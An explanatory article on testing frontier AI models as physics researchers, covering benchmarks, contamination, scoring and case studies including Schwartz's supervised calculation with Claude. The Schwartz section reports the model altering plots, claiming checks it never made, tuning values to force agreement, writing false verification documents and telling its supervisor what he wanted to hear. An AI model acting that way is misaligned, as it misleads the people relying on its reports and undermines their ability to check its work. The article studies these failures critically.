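# How scientists test whether AI can do expert research, and whether specialists will still be needed

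## What is being tested, and the kinds of evidence

Physicists and other scientists are testing whether general-purpose AI models can do the work of a trained researcher, including manipulating equations, writing and running code, analysing data, designing experiments and carrying a project through to a paper. The tests use frontier models, the most capable general models available at the time. In autumn 2026 these were often Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Theoretical physics has the richest record so far, partly because a theorist can state a problem in a paragraph and usually needs no laboratory to check the answer.

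A physicist can give a model a problem that would take an expert a day, or a student a year, and get an answer with a derivation some hours later, but then has to work out whether it is right. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a physicist who reported in October that Claude Opus 5.5 had recreated the core of his PhD thesis in 10 hours. The original took him a year and 500 pages of hand calculation. He was in an unusually good position to judge the result because he already knew the answer. Someone with a new problem doesn't, and checking 500 pages of algebra line by line would take up much of the time saved. His case is also uncertain evidence, because the model's training data may have included the result if the thesis was online.

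### The stages of a research project

A physics project involves choosing a question, turning it into a calculation or an experiment, deriving equations, writing code, measuring, checking, interpreting the result and writing it up. According to *Physics Is Different* (Smidt, 2026), no single physicist does all of this. The field relies on collaborations in which each specialist knows one part deeply and the neighbouring parts just well enough to talk to the people who do them. A claim that an AI is "as good as a physicist" is therefore unclear unless it specifies which part of the job.

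Most tests start rather late in the research process. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. In one, a fluid flows over a flat plate under stated conditions, and the solver must compute the width of the first dominant disturbances in the flow at a given height above the plate. The solver has to set up a computational domain, solve the equations of fluid flow numerically, extract the velocities at the right height and measure the structures in them. This takes substantial work, but somebody else had already decided that the width was worth computing and had fixed the height and the flow conditions. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that their test starts late. They explain that physicists first construct a theory, then find the right question to ask of it, and then convert that question into something calculable,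 and that a problem with a checkable answer exists only after those steps.

Evidence about one stage therefore does not carry over to another. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of those 50 problems. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) gave the same model whole projects, with little more than a research aim to start from, and the model passed 23% of its attempts. The tests also differ in subject matter and strictness of marking, so the gap can't be attributed to the missing stages alone, but one still could not have predicted the second score from the first.

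Both results come from tests of agents, which combine a language model with a harness. A language model on its own reads and produces text. The harness is software that connects it to tools such as a code runner, files and web search, and feeds their output back so that the model can work through many steps unaided. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are two common harnesses. Testers choose the model, harness, tools and time limit, any of which may affect the score. Chandra and colleagues, for example, ran a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek inside Codex, and acknowledge that other combinations might do better.

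### Kinds of evidence

Personal reports are the least rigorous evidence. OpenAI reports on its own site that the physicist Alex Lupsasca gave its GPT-5 Pro model an equation governing how a black hole responds to tides, with minimal guidance. After about 18 minutes, the model returned the hidden symmetries that he had spent months deriving. Such a story can show that something happened once, but not how often the same model failed on other people's equations, because people mostly publicise successes. The person giving the report may also have a conflict of interest. For example, Kagan-Kans discloses that Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin, who runs AI agents around the clock, gets a free high-tier subscription from OpenAI. That does not make his account wrong, but it is relevant to how much weight a reader gives it.

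A supervised project goes further. A physicist directs a model over days or weeks, much like a student, and publishes the result so that other specialists can check it. They often cannot check who did what, because the paper may leave out failed runs and hints that rescued the calculation. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of research, mostly AI research. Code was available for 83% of the systems, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces that an outsider needs to reproduce a run. The sample is small and the survey presents its rates as rough indications, but they suggest that hidden human help and selection among many attempts are hard to rule out from published material.

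In a public challenge, someone, often a sceptic, names a problem before any model has solved it. This fixes the question in advance and makes failure visible, at least in principle. But the challenge covers only one problem, chosen by one person. A problem famous enough to make a good challenge also tends to have a large literature, which the model was probably trained on.

A benchmark replaces the single problem with a fixed set of problems and a scoring rule. If a problem is well-posed, meaning its statement determines one checkable answer, the benchmark supplies a reference solution that it treats as correct. Testers can then compare models under equal conditions and count failures as well as successes. The marking then becomes the main weakness. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed answers that six physics benchmarks had marked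 wrong and found that most of the faults were in the marking or the questions.

End-to-end tests give an agent a research aim and leave it to plan the work, carry it out and write it up. These tests come closest to the job itself. Because a whole paper has no single right answer, testers mark it against a rubric, a list of criteria written by an expert, and usually check the numerical results as well. Applying a rubric takes judgement, and the judge is often another AI model. You et al. graded every attempt with an OpenAI model. When they regraded a portion with Claude Opus 5.5, it was more lenient towards work from its own model family.

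Surveys measure scientists' opinions of the tools. They rely on self-report, which is a weakness because people are poor judges of how long a task would have taken them without the tool. Some of the first reports on reasoning models were of this kind. In September 2024, within days of OpenAI's release of o1-preview, a model trained to work through a problem step by step before answering, almost twenty researchers connected with Los Alamos National Laboratory and the University of Michigan tried it on 16 technical challenges. *Implications of new Reasoning Capabilities for Science and Security* (Pruet, Duraisamy and colleagues, 2024) reports that most rated it about equal to a master's or PhD student as an assistant, found frequent errors and considered expert supervision essential. The paper does not present the exercise as statistically rigorous. Two years later, GPT-6 Astra was solving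 specialists' unpublished problems from a single prompt, without hints.

### Contamination

Models learn from much of the public internet, so a test question that has appeared online may be in their training data. Contamination means that a test's answers, or close variants of them, are in a model's training data. A contaminated score measures recall at least as much as ability.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives unusually direct evidence that test questions leak into training data. It tested four base models, which have been through general training but not the later tuning that makes a chat assistant. Each model received a few solved examples and a test question, and could keep writing after its answer. One of them, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, wrote out further questions and answers from the same tests, although none of that text was in its input. It reproduced 34.6% of GPQA,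 a set of graduate-level science questions, while the other three reproduced none of it. Marking every leaked item wrong lowered ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first of the four to last. That correction is harsh, since ERNIE might have solved some of those items without relying on memory. However, the matching rule was strict and did not count questions memorised in paraphrase.

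An agent with web access can also find the test online while taking it. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three degrees of this. Search results may reveal only that a question belongs to a benchmark. A page may contain the question's exact wording without the answer, which narrows the search. Or a page may give the answer, so the agent only has to copy it.

This is why testers want unpublished problems, though even these don't fully protect against leaks. Some of the experts who wrote problems for Chandra and colleagues had used AI tools to help solve them, so an answer could have leaked that way. Many contributors also took a calculation from one of their own recent papers and changed its parameters, which might favor a model that remembers the original paper. Whether that advantage is unfair depends on the purpose of the test. A human expert would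 begin by looking the paper up, so this kind of memory is arguably part of the skill for anyone who wants a research assistant. But it makes the result harder to interpret if the aim is to measure reasoning alone.

### How testers count successes

Models give different answers on different runs, so testers often have an agent attempt each problem several times. An attempt is one complete run of an agent on one task; many papers call it a rollout. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at each of five problems:

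| Problem | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | right |
| B | right | right | right | right |
| C | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| D | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |
| E | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Eleven of the 20 attempts succeed, so mean@4, the average success rate over four attempts, is 55%. Pass@1 is the share of single attempts that succeed. Averaged over all 20 attempts, it is also 55%, but a tester who ran each problem only once would have reported 40%, 60% or 80%, depending on which column they got. Chandra and colleagues ran their full set once per agent in each setting to save time and money, and they ask readers to keep that uncertainty in mind. Pass@4 is the share of problems solved at least once in four attempts, which here is four out of five, or 80%.

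Ansari and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the physics questions in a benchmark called Humanity's Last Exam, after experts had corrected the marking and removed faulty questions. The model averaged 78.7% correct over four attempts at each question (mean@4) and answered 91.4% of the questions correctly at least once in four attempts (pass@4), a difference of 12.7 percentage points.

Which figure matters depends on whether the user can recognise a right answer. The Perimeter Institute, a Canadian centre for theoretical physics, describes AI as most useful on problems that are hard to solve but easy to verify, where physicists can let a model guess many times and throw out the failures. For such problems, pass@4 is a fair guide. Mean@4 is a much better guide for a physicist who has four long derivations that disagree and no quick way to test any of them, though the physicist can't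 use either score to decide which derivation to believe.

### Why physics lacks a proof checker's standard

Mathematicians can use a proof assistant, such as Lean, to check proofs that nobody can verify at a glance. They write the definitions and proof in its language, and a small core program checks that every step follows. If a proof of the intended statement passes, it does not matter who or what wrote it. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, under an outside force, can break down in finite time. It also published a Lean version, so readers do not have to trust the AI to accept the theorem. Lean cannot show whether any real fluid does this, because the theorem is only about the equations.

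Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith (2026), in *The Future of AI-assisted Physics*, divide the problem into three questions: whether the formal statement follows from the proof, whether that statement means what the physicist had in mind, and whether its assumptions suit the system at hand. A proof assistant such as Lean settles only the first. In a deliberately tiny example, they define a particle as a positive mass and a velocity, define its kinetic energy as half the mass times the velocity squared, and have Lean confirm that the energy is never negative. Lean would accept the same proof from someone who meant to describe a particle close to the speed of light, where that formula is wrong.

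Research calculations contain many such choices. Smidt explains that almost no real problem in physics has an exact solution, so physicists expand in series, drop small terms or replace the system with a simpler model. Knowing which details to ignore is a large part of the skill. An approximation that is harmless in one setting can ruin the result in another, even if every line of algebra is correct.

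Most accepted results in physics have no proof to check. Douglas (2026), in *Axioms for physical reasoning*, discusses the Seiberg–Witten solution, an exact description of the low-energy behaviour of a particular quantum field theory. Proving it from first principles is out of reach, but physicists regard it as certain because the physical arguments for it fit together and independent calculations agree. Douglas thinks this makes AI-generated physics risky because software can catch a wrong step of algebra, but the characteristic AI error is a hallucinated assumption, an unphysical premise presented as though it had been derived. Douglas proposes writing the physical assumptions into Lean as a short list of named hypotheses and letting the program confirm what follows from them. A physicist must still judge the list, but it is much shorter than the argument.

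Nearly all of physics lacks such a formal version, so physicists rely on older checks. They take limits in which the answer is already known, test symmetries, repeat the calculation by another method, calculate numerically and compare with experiment. A check works only if it is independent of the result it tests. You et al. found agents validating their results with methods that relied on the same wrong assumption as the results, and a check of that kind passes without revealing the error.

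## A calculation supervised like a student's project: Schwartz and Claude

Over the last two weeks of December 2025, Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard professor and author of a well-known textbook on quantum field theory, supervised Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on a particle-physics calculation that nobody had completed. Schwartz typed instructions, and the model did the algebra, wrote and ran the code, and drafted the paper, which came out on 5 January 2026. Schwartz (2026) writes in *Vibe physics* that the model altered plots to make them look better and reported checks it had not made. It took about a week to get from a convincing draft to correct results.

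### The C-parameter and its shoulder

When an electron and a positron annihilate at high energy, they often produce a quark and an antiquark, which fly apart and turn into two narrow sprays of particles, called jets. If the quark or antiquark radiates an energetic gluon, the particle that carries the strong nuclear force, a third jet forms. The C-parameter describes the shape of such an event with one number. To calculate it, physicists multiply the energies of each pair of particles by the squared sine of the angle between them, add up the results for all pairs, multiply the sum by three and divide by the square of the total energy.

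Two back-to-back jets give C = 0, because the sine of 180° is zero. Three equal jets at 120° to one another give C = 3/4, the highest value possible when all the particles travel in a single plane. Particles spread evenly in all directions give C = 1.

Physicists can't solve quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong force, exactly for these collisions, so they expand the prediction in powers of the strong coupling, which is about 0.118 at the relevant energies. The first term that gives C a value above zero covers events with one quark, one antiquark and one gluon. Three momenta that add up to zero lie in a plane, so C can't exceed 3/4 in these events, and the predicted distribution drops abruptly from a finite height to zero there. Physicists call this edge a Sudakov shoulder.

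The next term, which allows a fourth particle, is large just above C = 3/4, although it should be a small correction. The only events there are three-jet events with either an extra low-energy gluon or a jet that has split into two nearly parallel particles, and both are very likely according to the theory. The correction therefore contains logarithms of the distance from 3/4, which grow without limit as C approaches 3/4 from above. With the coefficients in Schwartz's paper, *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (2026), the logarithms equal about a fifth of the height of the drop when C is 0.79, 1.5 times that height when C is 0.754, and four times when C is 0.7504. Later terms contain higher powers of the same logarithms, so calculating one more term does not help.

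Resummation adds up the largest logarithms from all the terms at once. It relies on a factorization theorem, a formula that splits the prediction near the edge into factors. A hard function describes the production of the three jets, a jet function describes the splitting inside each jet, and a soft function describes faint radiation at wide angles. Each factor has a natural energy scale at which it contains no large logarithms. Physicists calculate each factor at its own scale, then use a differential equation to bring them all to a common scale. Resummation removes the infinite spike, and to leading order the curve above 3/4 starts at the height where the curve below 3/4 ended.

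Much of the groundwork already existed. Stefano Catani and Bryan Webber identified the problem in 1997 and summed the largest set of logarithms. In a 2022 paper, Schwartz, Arindam Bhattacharya and Xiaoyuan Zhang carried out a fuller resummation for two other measures of event shape. Claude reviewed that paper in *Task 1.1*, one of the working files that Anthropic hosts, and the new project extended its method to the C-parameter.

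### The choice of problem and the plan

Schwartz chose a problem at the level of a second-year student's project. At Harvard, first-year theory students mostly take classes. In their second year they start well-defined projects, often follow-ups to earlier work, with established methods and nearly guaranteed success. Later they choose their own directions, decide which approximations matter and sometimes find that the original question was wrong. Schwartz reasoned that models could already do the coursework, and that a model unable to manage a second-year project would have no chance with an open-ended one. He was also confident that he could do the calculation himself, so he could check every step.

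Schwartz first asked for the whole paper in one prompt, which specified the derivation, the numerical checks and the final plot. Every frontier model failed. He then set himself rules for coaching Claude through it. He would type text prompts into Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, and never edit a file himself. He would not paste in his own calculations, but he could paste in work by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or Google's Gemini 3.0 if he had also obtained it through text prompts.

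The three models each proposed a plan, and Schwartz had them merge the best parts. Claude broke the merged plan into 102 tasks in seven stages. It saved each task in its own file, with a summary for each stage, and read the earlier summaries before going on. Schwartz says this helped a great deal because models work better with material they can look up than with what they must keep in a long conversation. The first pass through the seven stages took about two and a half hours.

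Schwartz had to supervise even that pass. Claude said it was ready for the second stage after finishing only seven of the 14 tasks in the first. It later crashed and lost its place, and tried to merge two tasks into one. Schwartz told it to do one task at a time and wait for him to read the summary. For the numerical work, Claude compiled EVENT2, an old Fortran program that simulates these collisions, and wrote scripts to analyse the output. It ran the program well but got factors of two and the binning of histograms wrong. After a few tries, the theory and simulation agreed.

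### A professional-looking draft with wrong physics

By the end of the third day, Claude had finished 65 tasks and a 20-page first draft. Schwartz thought the draft looked professional until he read it properly. The 22 December version, *Next-to-Leading Logarithmic Resummation for the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder in e+e− Annihilation* (Schwartz, 2025), names Claude as second author, and its table of contents runs to page 70.

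Readers can spot one of Claude's errors without knowing any physics. To show that three equal jets give C = 3/4, Claude wrote that 6 × 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 equals 2/9 × 3, and that this equals 3/4. Both equalities are false, since the first product is 2/9 and the second is 2/3. The correct calculation divides 2/9 by 8/27 to get 3/4, a value that was already in the literature.

The worst error was in the factorization formula, on which everything else depended. Claude had reused the jet functions from the earlier work on other event shapes, with a change of scale. Those functions depend only on a jet's mass, but the C-parameter also depends on the direction in which the jet splits. If the jet splits within the plane of the three jets, the event stays flat and C cannot rise above 3/4. If it splits at right angles to the plane, C rises the most. The draft's formula made C rise by the same amount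 in both cases, which contradicts the limit for flat events. The error is easy to see once someone has pointed to the jet functions, but Schwartz missed it at first because the formula looked natural.

The draft also contains a misleading check. The soft anomalous dimension determines how the soft function changes with energy scale. Claude gave a value for it, supposedly from a direct calculation, and presented its agreement with a consistency condition as a nontrivial check of the formula. That value depends on the number of quark types, but at this order the soft function describes a single gluon radiated by the three jets, and its calculation does not involve that number. The finished paper gives a different value without this dependence. The value in the draft was the one needed to satisfy the consistency condition given the draft's other ingredients, some of which were wrong.

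Comparison with known results did not expose the problem either. The two coefficients that multiply the logarithms in the first correction are the same in the draft and the finished paper, apart from notation, and both versions match Catani and Webber's 1997 paper. This agreement is weaker evidence because Claude had read that paper beforehand; another of its working files, *Task 1.2*, is a review of it.

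### How Schwartz found the errors

Schwartz found some of the errors by questioning details that looked odd. When he asked about a term containing the logarithm of 3, Claude replied that it had only been masking the problem. Further checking showed that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make plots match instead of looking for the mistake. Schwartz also had Claude compare the draft with its own task files, one by one, which often revealed formulas that disagreed with Claude's notes.

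After a couple of days of corrections, Claude no longer found anything wrong when Schwartz asked. It then produced a plot with an uncertainty band that looked excellent. Theorists estimate the uncertainty of such a prediction by varying the energy scales they have to choose and seeing how far the curve moves. Schwartz had asked for variations of the hard, jet and soft scales. Claude left out the hard variations because they seemed too large, then adjusted the curve to make it smoother. Schwartz does not explain exactly how he found out, except to say that the plots were too good, but he then decided to check every step himself. For the final version, Claude calculated the curve on a grid of 495 combinations of settings and used the full spread of the valid results as the band.

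The jet functions took longer. Schwartz spent hours working out that they were the problem. He then needed only a short prompt, which told Claude that its treatment of the jets was wrong and that it had to derive a new jet function from first principles. Claude did so and redid the calculations that depended on it. It had not found the error on its own, even when asked earlier to look for mistakes.

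Schwartz also had to tell Claude which standard checks to make and walk it through them. For example, the answer must not depend on the arbitrary scale at which the factors are combined, and the resummed formula must match the ordinary expansion when cut off at the same order. Each check revealed bugs in the equations or the code. Claude took about five minutes per check, while Schwartz estimated that a student who did not know how to do one might need two weeks.

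Asking Claude to verify its own work was much less reliable. When Schwartz asked it to confirm that its formulas expanded correctly, it repeatedly wrote "verification" documents containing coefficients that were not in the paper, and it admitted this only when he challenged it. Elsewhere in the draft, it had simply asserted how soft radiation changes C, and it found this was wrong when he told it to start from scratch. Hours of debugging a more accurate version of the resummation code revealed that Claude had replaced the paper's formula with a simpler one, which matched the expected result in one limit for trivial reasons.

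Claude tended to stop after finding one error, so Schwartz learned to keep asking until it found no new ones. He also put an instruction in its configuration file never to skip a step with phrases such as "this becomes", and to show the calculation or say that it did not know. Such instructions helped only a little. If he pressed too hard, Claude would after a while give whatever answer he seemed to want.

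Claude wrote out every calculation in more detail than the paper needed, and Schwartz had GPT and Gemini check the work before he checked it himself. They caught mistakes, and he took agreement among all three models as a good sign. But models from different companies can evidently make the same errors. Schwartz found a few places where all three had missed terms, and none of them could correctly apply a standard convention for subtracting infinities, which left a stray logarithm of 4π in the result.

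### The finished paper

The corrected jet functions account for the direction of splitting, so a split within the plane no longer pushes C above 3/4. Claude also compared the logarithms with EVENT2, which calculates the first correction numerically without using the factorization theorem. When Claude subtracted the predicted logarithms from the simulated distribution, the remainder was smooth up to the edge, as it should be if the coefficients are right. The new theorem and the new jet and soft functions are the main contribution.

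The numerical prediction has an uncertainty of 15–20% near the shoulder, and a small jump, well within that margin, remains at exactly 3/4. Schwartz describes the result as a prediction that experiments can test. But the existing data from CERN's old LEP collider are sparse in this region, and anyone using them would first have to correct for the way quarks and gluons turn into ordinary particles. A precise test would need a future collider.

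Schwartz wanted Claude as a co-author, but the preprint server does not allow it, on the grounds that a model cannot take responsibility for a paper. He is the sole author and accepts full responsibility for the content. His contribution statement credits Claude with all the calculations, including the soft function. That is slightly too generous, because by his own account GPT solved the hardest integral, which was in the soft function, and Claude then incorporated the solution.

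### The rating as a second-year student

Schwartz concludes that models reached the level of a first-year graduate student around August 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-5 could do the coursework for practically any Harvard course. He puts them at the level of a second-year student by December, with Claude Opus 4.5. He does not think they could yet do original theoretical physics on their own. In his view, they lacked taste, a sense of which ideas are likely to lead somewhere.

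The rating is based on the difficulty of a project that Claude finished with Schwartz's help, and it averages over very uneven abilities. Claude did integrals, code and literature searches much faster than any student, and it produced 110 versions of the paper. It was worse than a competent student at keeping notation consistent. When the paper's conventions differed from the textbook ones, Claude kept reverting to the textbook ones, even after writing down the paper's.

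Claude's mistakes also look different from a student's. Schwartz says that he would have had to check everything in a student's first project too, but that no student would have given him a complete draft after three days and told him it was perfect. A supervisor can usually tell from a student's rough pages what the student doesn't understand. Claude's pages looked equally finished whether or not it had done the calculation, so Schwartz could not tell from their appearance where to look for mistakes.

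A second-year project is also meant to train the student to take on a harder problem with less help. Schwartz says that routine analysis like the work he gave Claude is one of the main ways students learn. Schwartz himself learned how to supervise the model and kept prompts and working habits he could reuse, but nothing in his account suggests that Claude needed less checking by the end.

Schwartz saved little time on supervision. He estimates that he spent 50–60 hours, about what a professor would spend on a student in a year of weekly one-hour meetings. But he could fit those hours into two weeks because Claude returned each answer in minutes. The project also took 270 sessions, about 40 hours of computing for simulations and about 36 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The log contains 51,248 messages. That would be about one every four seconds of Schwartz's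 time, so most were presumably automatic exchanges between the model and its tools.

### How far the case can be trusted

The time saving is an estimate, since nobody did the project without AI to compare. Schwartz thinks it would have taken one to two years with a second-year student, or three to five months if he had worked alone. Two weeks with Claude is six to eleven times faster than his solo estimate, so his claim of a tenfold speedup is near the top of that range. The speedup is larger relative to the student estimate, but that compares an expert using a model with a beginner who is still learning the subject.

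Schwartz's expertise is also hard to separate from the result. Although the rules kept his calculations out of the conversation, he still guided Claude with his judgement. In his prompt about the jet functions, he gave no equations but told Claude which part of a long paper was wrong and what kind of object was missing. Someone without his background would not have known to do this. Anthropic (2026) likewise describes the project as one in which Claude carried out calculations under close human supervision. The experiment is therefore evidence of what a specialist can do with the model on a problem he could have solved himself, but weak evidence of what the model would produce for anyone else.

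It is also a single project, and the account appeared as a guest post on the website of the company that sells Claude, which has little reason to publish a professor's story about two wasted weeks. Schwartz is also an AI enthusiast. Chua (2026) reports in *Is 'vibe physics' the future?* that he predicted in a talk that same month that language models would surpass human intelligence within five years. But his account includes many details that reflect badly on Claude, and readers can check the most important of these, the faulty jet functions, in the public draft of 22 December.

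Outside scrutiny of the finished paper has been light. Karthik Duraisamy, who also took part in the 2024 trial of o1-preview, says in a blog post (Duraisamy, 2026) that he confirmed with physics colleagues that the work was "not a toy demo". That suggests the work is serious, but such a check would not have caught a wrong jet function. Schwartz thanks Bhattacharya and Zhang, his co-authors on the earlier resummation, for discussions. He also says that other physicists are using the paper and that a follow-up project will compare its results with experimental data. As of March 2026, he had not mentioned a journal acceptance or an independent repetition of the calculation.

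## Missing steps supplied by a model: a gluon formula and a jamming identity

Schwartz could have done his calculation without Claude, but in two other projects from the first half of 2026, the physicists were stuck until a model supplied the missing step. One project produced a formula for scattering amplitudes, the mathematical expressions physicists use to calculate how likely particles are to scatter in a given way. The other produced a proof that two numbers in the theory of jammed spheres add up to exactly 1.

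### Lupsasca's tests

The gluon project came about through Alex Lupsasca, the black-hole theorist who tested GPT-5 Pro on his own research. In early 2025 he had tried only the free version of ChatGPT and thought it was mainly useful for proofreading grant proposals, according to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026). Then he got stuck on an equation for the magnetic fields around pulsars, and a friend suggested a paid model. It solved the equation in 11 minutes using an identity from a 1950s Norwegian mathematics journal, though the answer contained a typo.

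The test with the black-hole equation changed Lupsasca's mind. OpenAI's *How Alex Lupsasca learned to trust AI for real physics* (2026) mentions only the successful attempt, but Lupsasca gives a fuller account in his part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025). On the first attempt, the model ran for five minutes and wrongly answered that the equation had only trivial symmetries. Lupsasca opened a new session and asked the same question about flat space, without a black hole, where the equation is simpler but has the same symmetry structure. The model got that right in about ten minutes, and when he asked about the black hole again, it found the symmetries.

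The model can't have copied them from his paper, which came out after its training data ended. But, as with the recreated PhD thesis, he could tell the first answer was wrong because he already knew the right one.

Lupsasca then tried colleagues' problems. At CERN, for example, the model took minutes on an exercise that a colleague would normally give PhD students a week to solve. In October 2025 Lupsasca took leave from Vanderbilt University and became the first hire of OpenAI's science programme, so he was an OpenAI employee when he gave his later accounts. The first person he invited to test the models was Andrew Strominger of Harvard, his former PhD supervisor.

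### Why the amplitudes were supposed to vanish

Strominger brought a problem about gluons. A gluon has plus helicity if its spin points along its direction of motion and minus helicity if its spin points against it. Physicists calculate a separate amplitude for each combination of helicities. They usually begin at tree level, the first approximation, which leaves out diagrams with closed loops. If exactly two gluons have minus helicity, the tree amplitude is a one-term formula that Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor published in 1986. If only one does, the textbook answer is zero.

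The textbook argument relies on counting vectors. Each of the n gluons contributes a polarization vector, which describes its spin. The amplitude is a plain number, so every polarization vector has to be multiplied by another vector, either a second polarization vector or a momentum. Physicists can write the polarization vectors in different ways without changing the amplitude, and with a single minus gluon, they can choose them so that the product of any two is zero. A nonzero term would then have to multiply each of the n polarization vectors by a momentum, but a tree diagram supplies at most n − 2 momenta, so every term is zero.

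Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026), in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, point out a gap in this argument. The convenient choice of polarization vectors requires dividing by quantities that measure how far each plus gluon is out of line with the minus gluon. If any of these quantities is zero, that choice is impossible and the argument fails.

The gap matters only in an unusual setting. The momentum of a massless particle can be split into two halves, called spinors. In ordinary spacetime each half determines the other, so two gluons whose first halves line up are travelling in the same direction. In Klein space, a mathematical spacetime with two dimensions of time and two of space, the halves are independent, so all the first halves can line up while the second halves differ. The amplitude is not zero in this case, which is called the half-collinear regime.

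The interest of this result is theoretical, since real particles don't exist in Klein space and no collider will measure it. Unexpectedly simple amplitudes have often revealed hidden structure in a theory, and these may also resolve a puzzle about self-dual Yang–Mills theory, a restricted version of the theory of gluons. Its classical equations have a wide variety of solutions, which tree diagrams should reproduce, but physicists had thought that nearly all of its tree amplitudes were zero.

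### Who did what in the gluon paper

Strominger, David Skinner of Cambridge and Alfredo Guevara of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton suspected that the amplitudes could exist, and Guevara worked them out. The paper derives a recursion, a rule that builds the amplitude for n gluons from those for fewer, and gives the results for up to six. Each result combines signs, +1 or −1, that depend on the momenta. The number of terms grows from one for three gluons to two for four, eight for five and 32 for six. The physicists thought a simpler form might exist but couldn't find it. They had tried ChatGPT in spring 2025, and Strominger says it "just fumbled".

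In early 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro rewrote the small cases for a narrower region, in which one incoming minus gluon decays into n − 1 plus gluons. There the 32 terms for six gluons become a product of four factors. The four-gluon case is small enough to show what kind of step this was. Write s₁₂ for the sign belonging to gluons 1 and 2, and so on. The original expression and the simplified one are:

½ (s₂₃s₄₁ + s₁₂s₃₄)  and  ¼ (s₁₂ + s₂₃)(s₃₄ + s₄₁)

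These two expressions are equal in the decay region but not in general, so rearranging the algebra alone would not turn one into the other. If s₁₂ and s₃₄ are +1 and the other two are −1, the first gives 1 and the second gives 0. In the decay region, conservation of momentum rules out that combination, and the expressions agree for all the others that remain.

GPT-5.2 Pro used these cases to guess a formula for any number of gluons. It is a product of n − 2 factors, each of which is half the sum of two signs. One sign comes from comparing two neighbouring gluons in the list, and the other from comparing the minus gluon with the combined momentum of the plus gluons up to that point. Each factor is −1, 0 or 1, so the product is too.

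It is less clear who thought of the decay region. Krys, who wrote his PhD on such amplitudes, gives his reading of the paper in *On theoretical physics, AI and human creativity* and credits GPT-5.2 Pro with helping to identify the region. Latent Space's *Doing Vibe Physics*, the notes to a podcast with Lupsasca, credits the model with the half-collinear regime, but a footnote describes one particle decaying into all the others, which is the narrower decay region. The transcripts that would settle this were not released.

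According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), an internal OpenAI model reasoned for about 12 hours, arrived at the same formula and proved it. The recursion adds up contributions from every way of cutting the list of gluons into consecutive groups. The proof shows that in the decay region any group of two or more plus gluons contributes nothing, so only the term with every gluon on its own remains. Conservation of momentum turns that term into the formula.

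The physicists then spent a week checking the solution by hand. They confirmed that the formula satisfies the recursion, which people had derived from standard theory. It also behaves correctly when one gluon's energy goes to zero, and it obeys several other identities required of gluon amplitudes.

Later calculations match parts of the result. *Amplitudes in self-dual (higher-spin) theories* (2026) reproduces examples of the nonzero amplitudes by another method, and *Self-Dual Yang-Mills in AdS4* (2026) recovers the four-gluon amplitude by calculating in a curved spacetime. In *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026), Miller also accepts that the amplitudes are nonzero in Klein space, though he is preparing a paper with Guevara and so is not fully independent.

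### The same calculation for gravity

The same five authors next gave GPT-5.2 Pro the gluon paper and asked it to do the same for gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. This time they published the transcript. Most of the prompts contain little physics, and some are as short as "go ahead" or "yes please do that". The preprint appeared 15 days after the conversation began. OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026) reports that most of that time was spent checking and writing up the results.

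OpenAI credits the model with a surprising use of the matrix-tree theorem, a result about counting networks. But in one of the prompts Krys lists, the physicists told the model to simplify an expression with that theorem, so they steered at least that step, even if the model had suggested the theorem earlier. They also had the gluon paper as a template. Krys still thinks extending that work to gravity would have taken experts weeks or months, because gravity needs different identities and consistency checks.

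### Jammed spheres and a sum that came to 1

Jamming occurs when a collection of loose particles suddenly becomes rigid while staying disordered. Physics World's *AI model helps physics Nobel laureate out of a decade-old mathematical jam* illustrates this with tennis balls floating in a box. As the balls increase in number or size, each has less room to move, until they all hold one another in place.

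In 2014 Giorgio Parisi, who later won a Nobel prize, published a theory of jamming for spheres in a space of infinitely many dimensions with Francesco Zamponi and three other colleagues. Near the jamming transition, quantities such as the spread of contact forces follow power laws, and the theory gives their exponents. These exponents follow from two numbers, which the group calculated as a = 0.29213 and b = 0.70787. The two numbers added up to 1 to as many digits as the group could calculate, but they could not prove that the sum was exactly 1.

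The sum a + b mattered because of a rival theory. As spheres jam, the density of pairs separated by a tiny gap grows as the gap shrinks, with an exponent α equal to a/b, or 0.4127. A second exponent, θ = 0.4231, describes how rare very weak contact forces are. Matthieu Wyart and colleagues had assumed instead that a jammed packing is only just mechanically stable, and derived α = 1/(2 + θ), which also gives 0.4127. If a + b is exactly 1, the infinite-dimensional theory implies Wyart's relation exactly, so the match is not a coincidence.

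Parisi and Zamponi (2026) explain in *A proof of an identity for the critical exponents of jamming* that they had missed the proof because they expected a deep, hidden relationship between two functions in the theory and never tried the simpler approach that worked. *Universality of the SAT-UNSAT (jamming) threshold in non-convex continuous constraint satisfaction problems* (2017) had already given an indirect analytical argument for the identity and remarked that a direct proof from the equations must be possible in principle.

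Parisi suggested trying an AI. The two physicists first had Claude Opus 4.7 study the equations numerically and write a program that reproduced the 2014 values to high precision, then asked it for a proof. The conversation took 40 prompts, and they credit Claude with deriving the proof essentially by itself.

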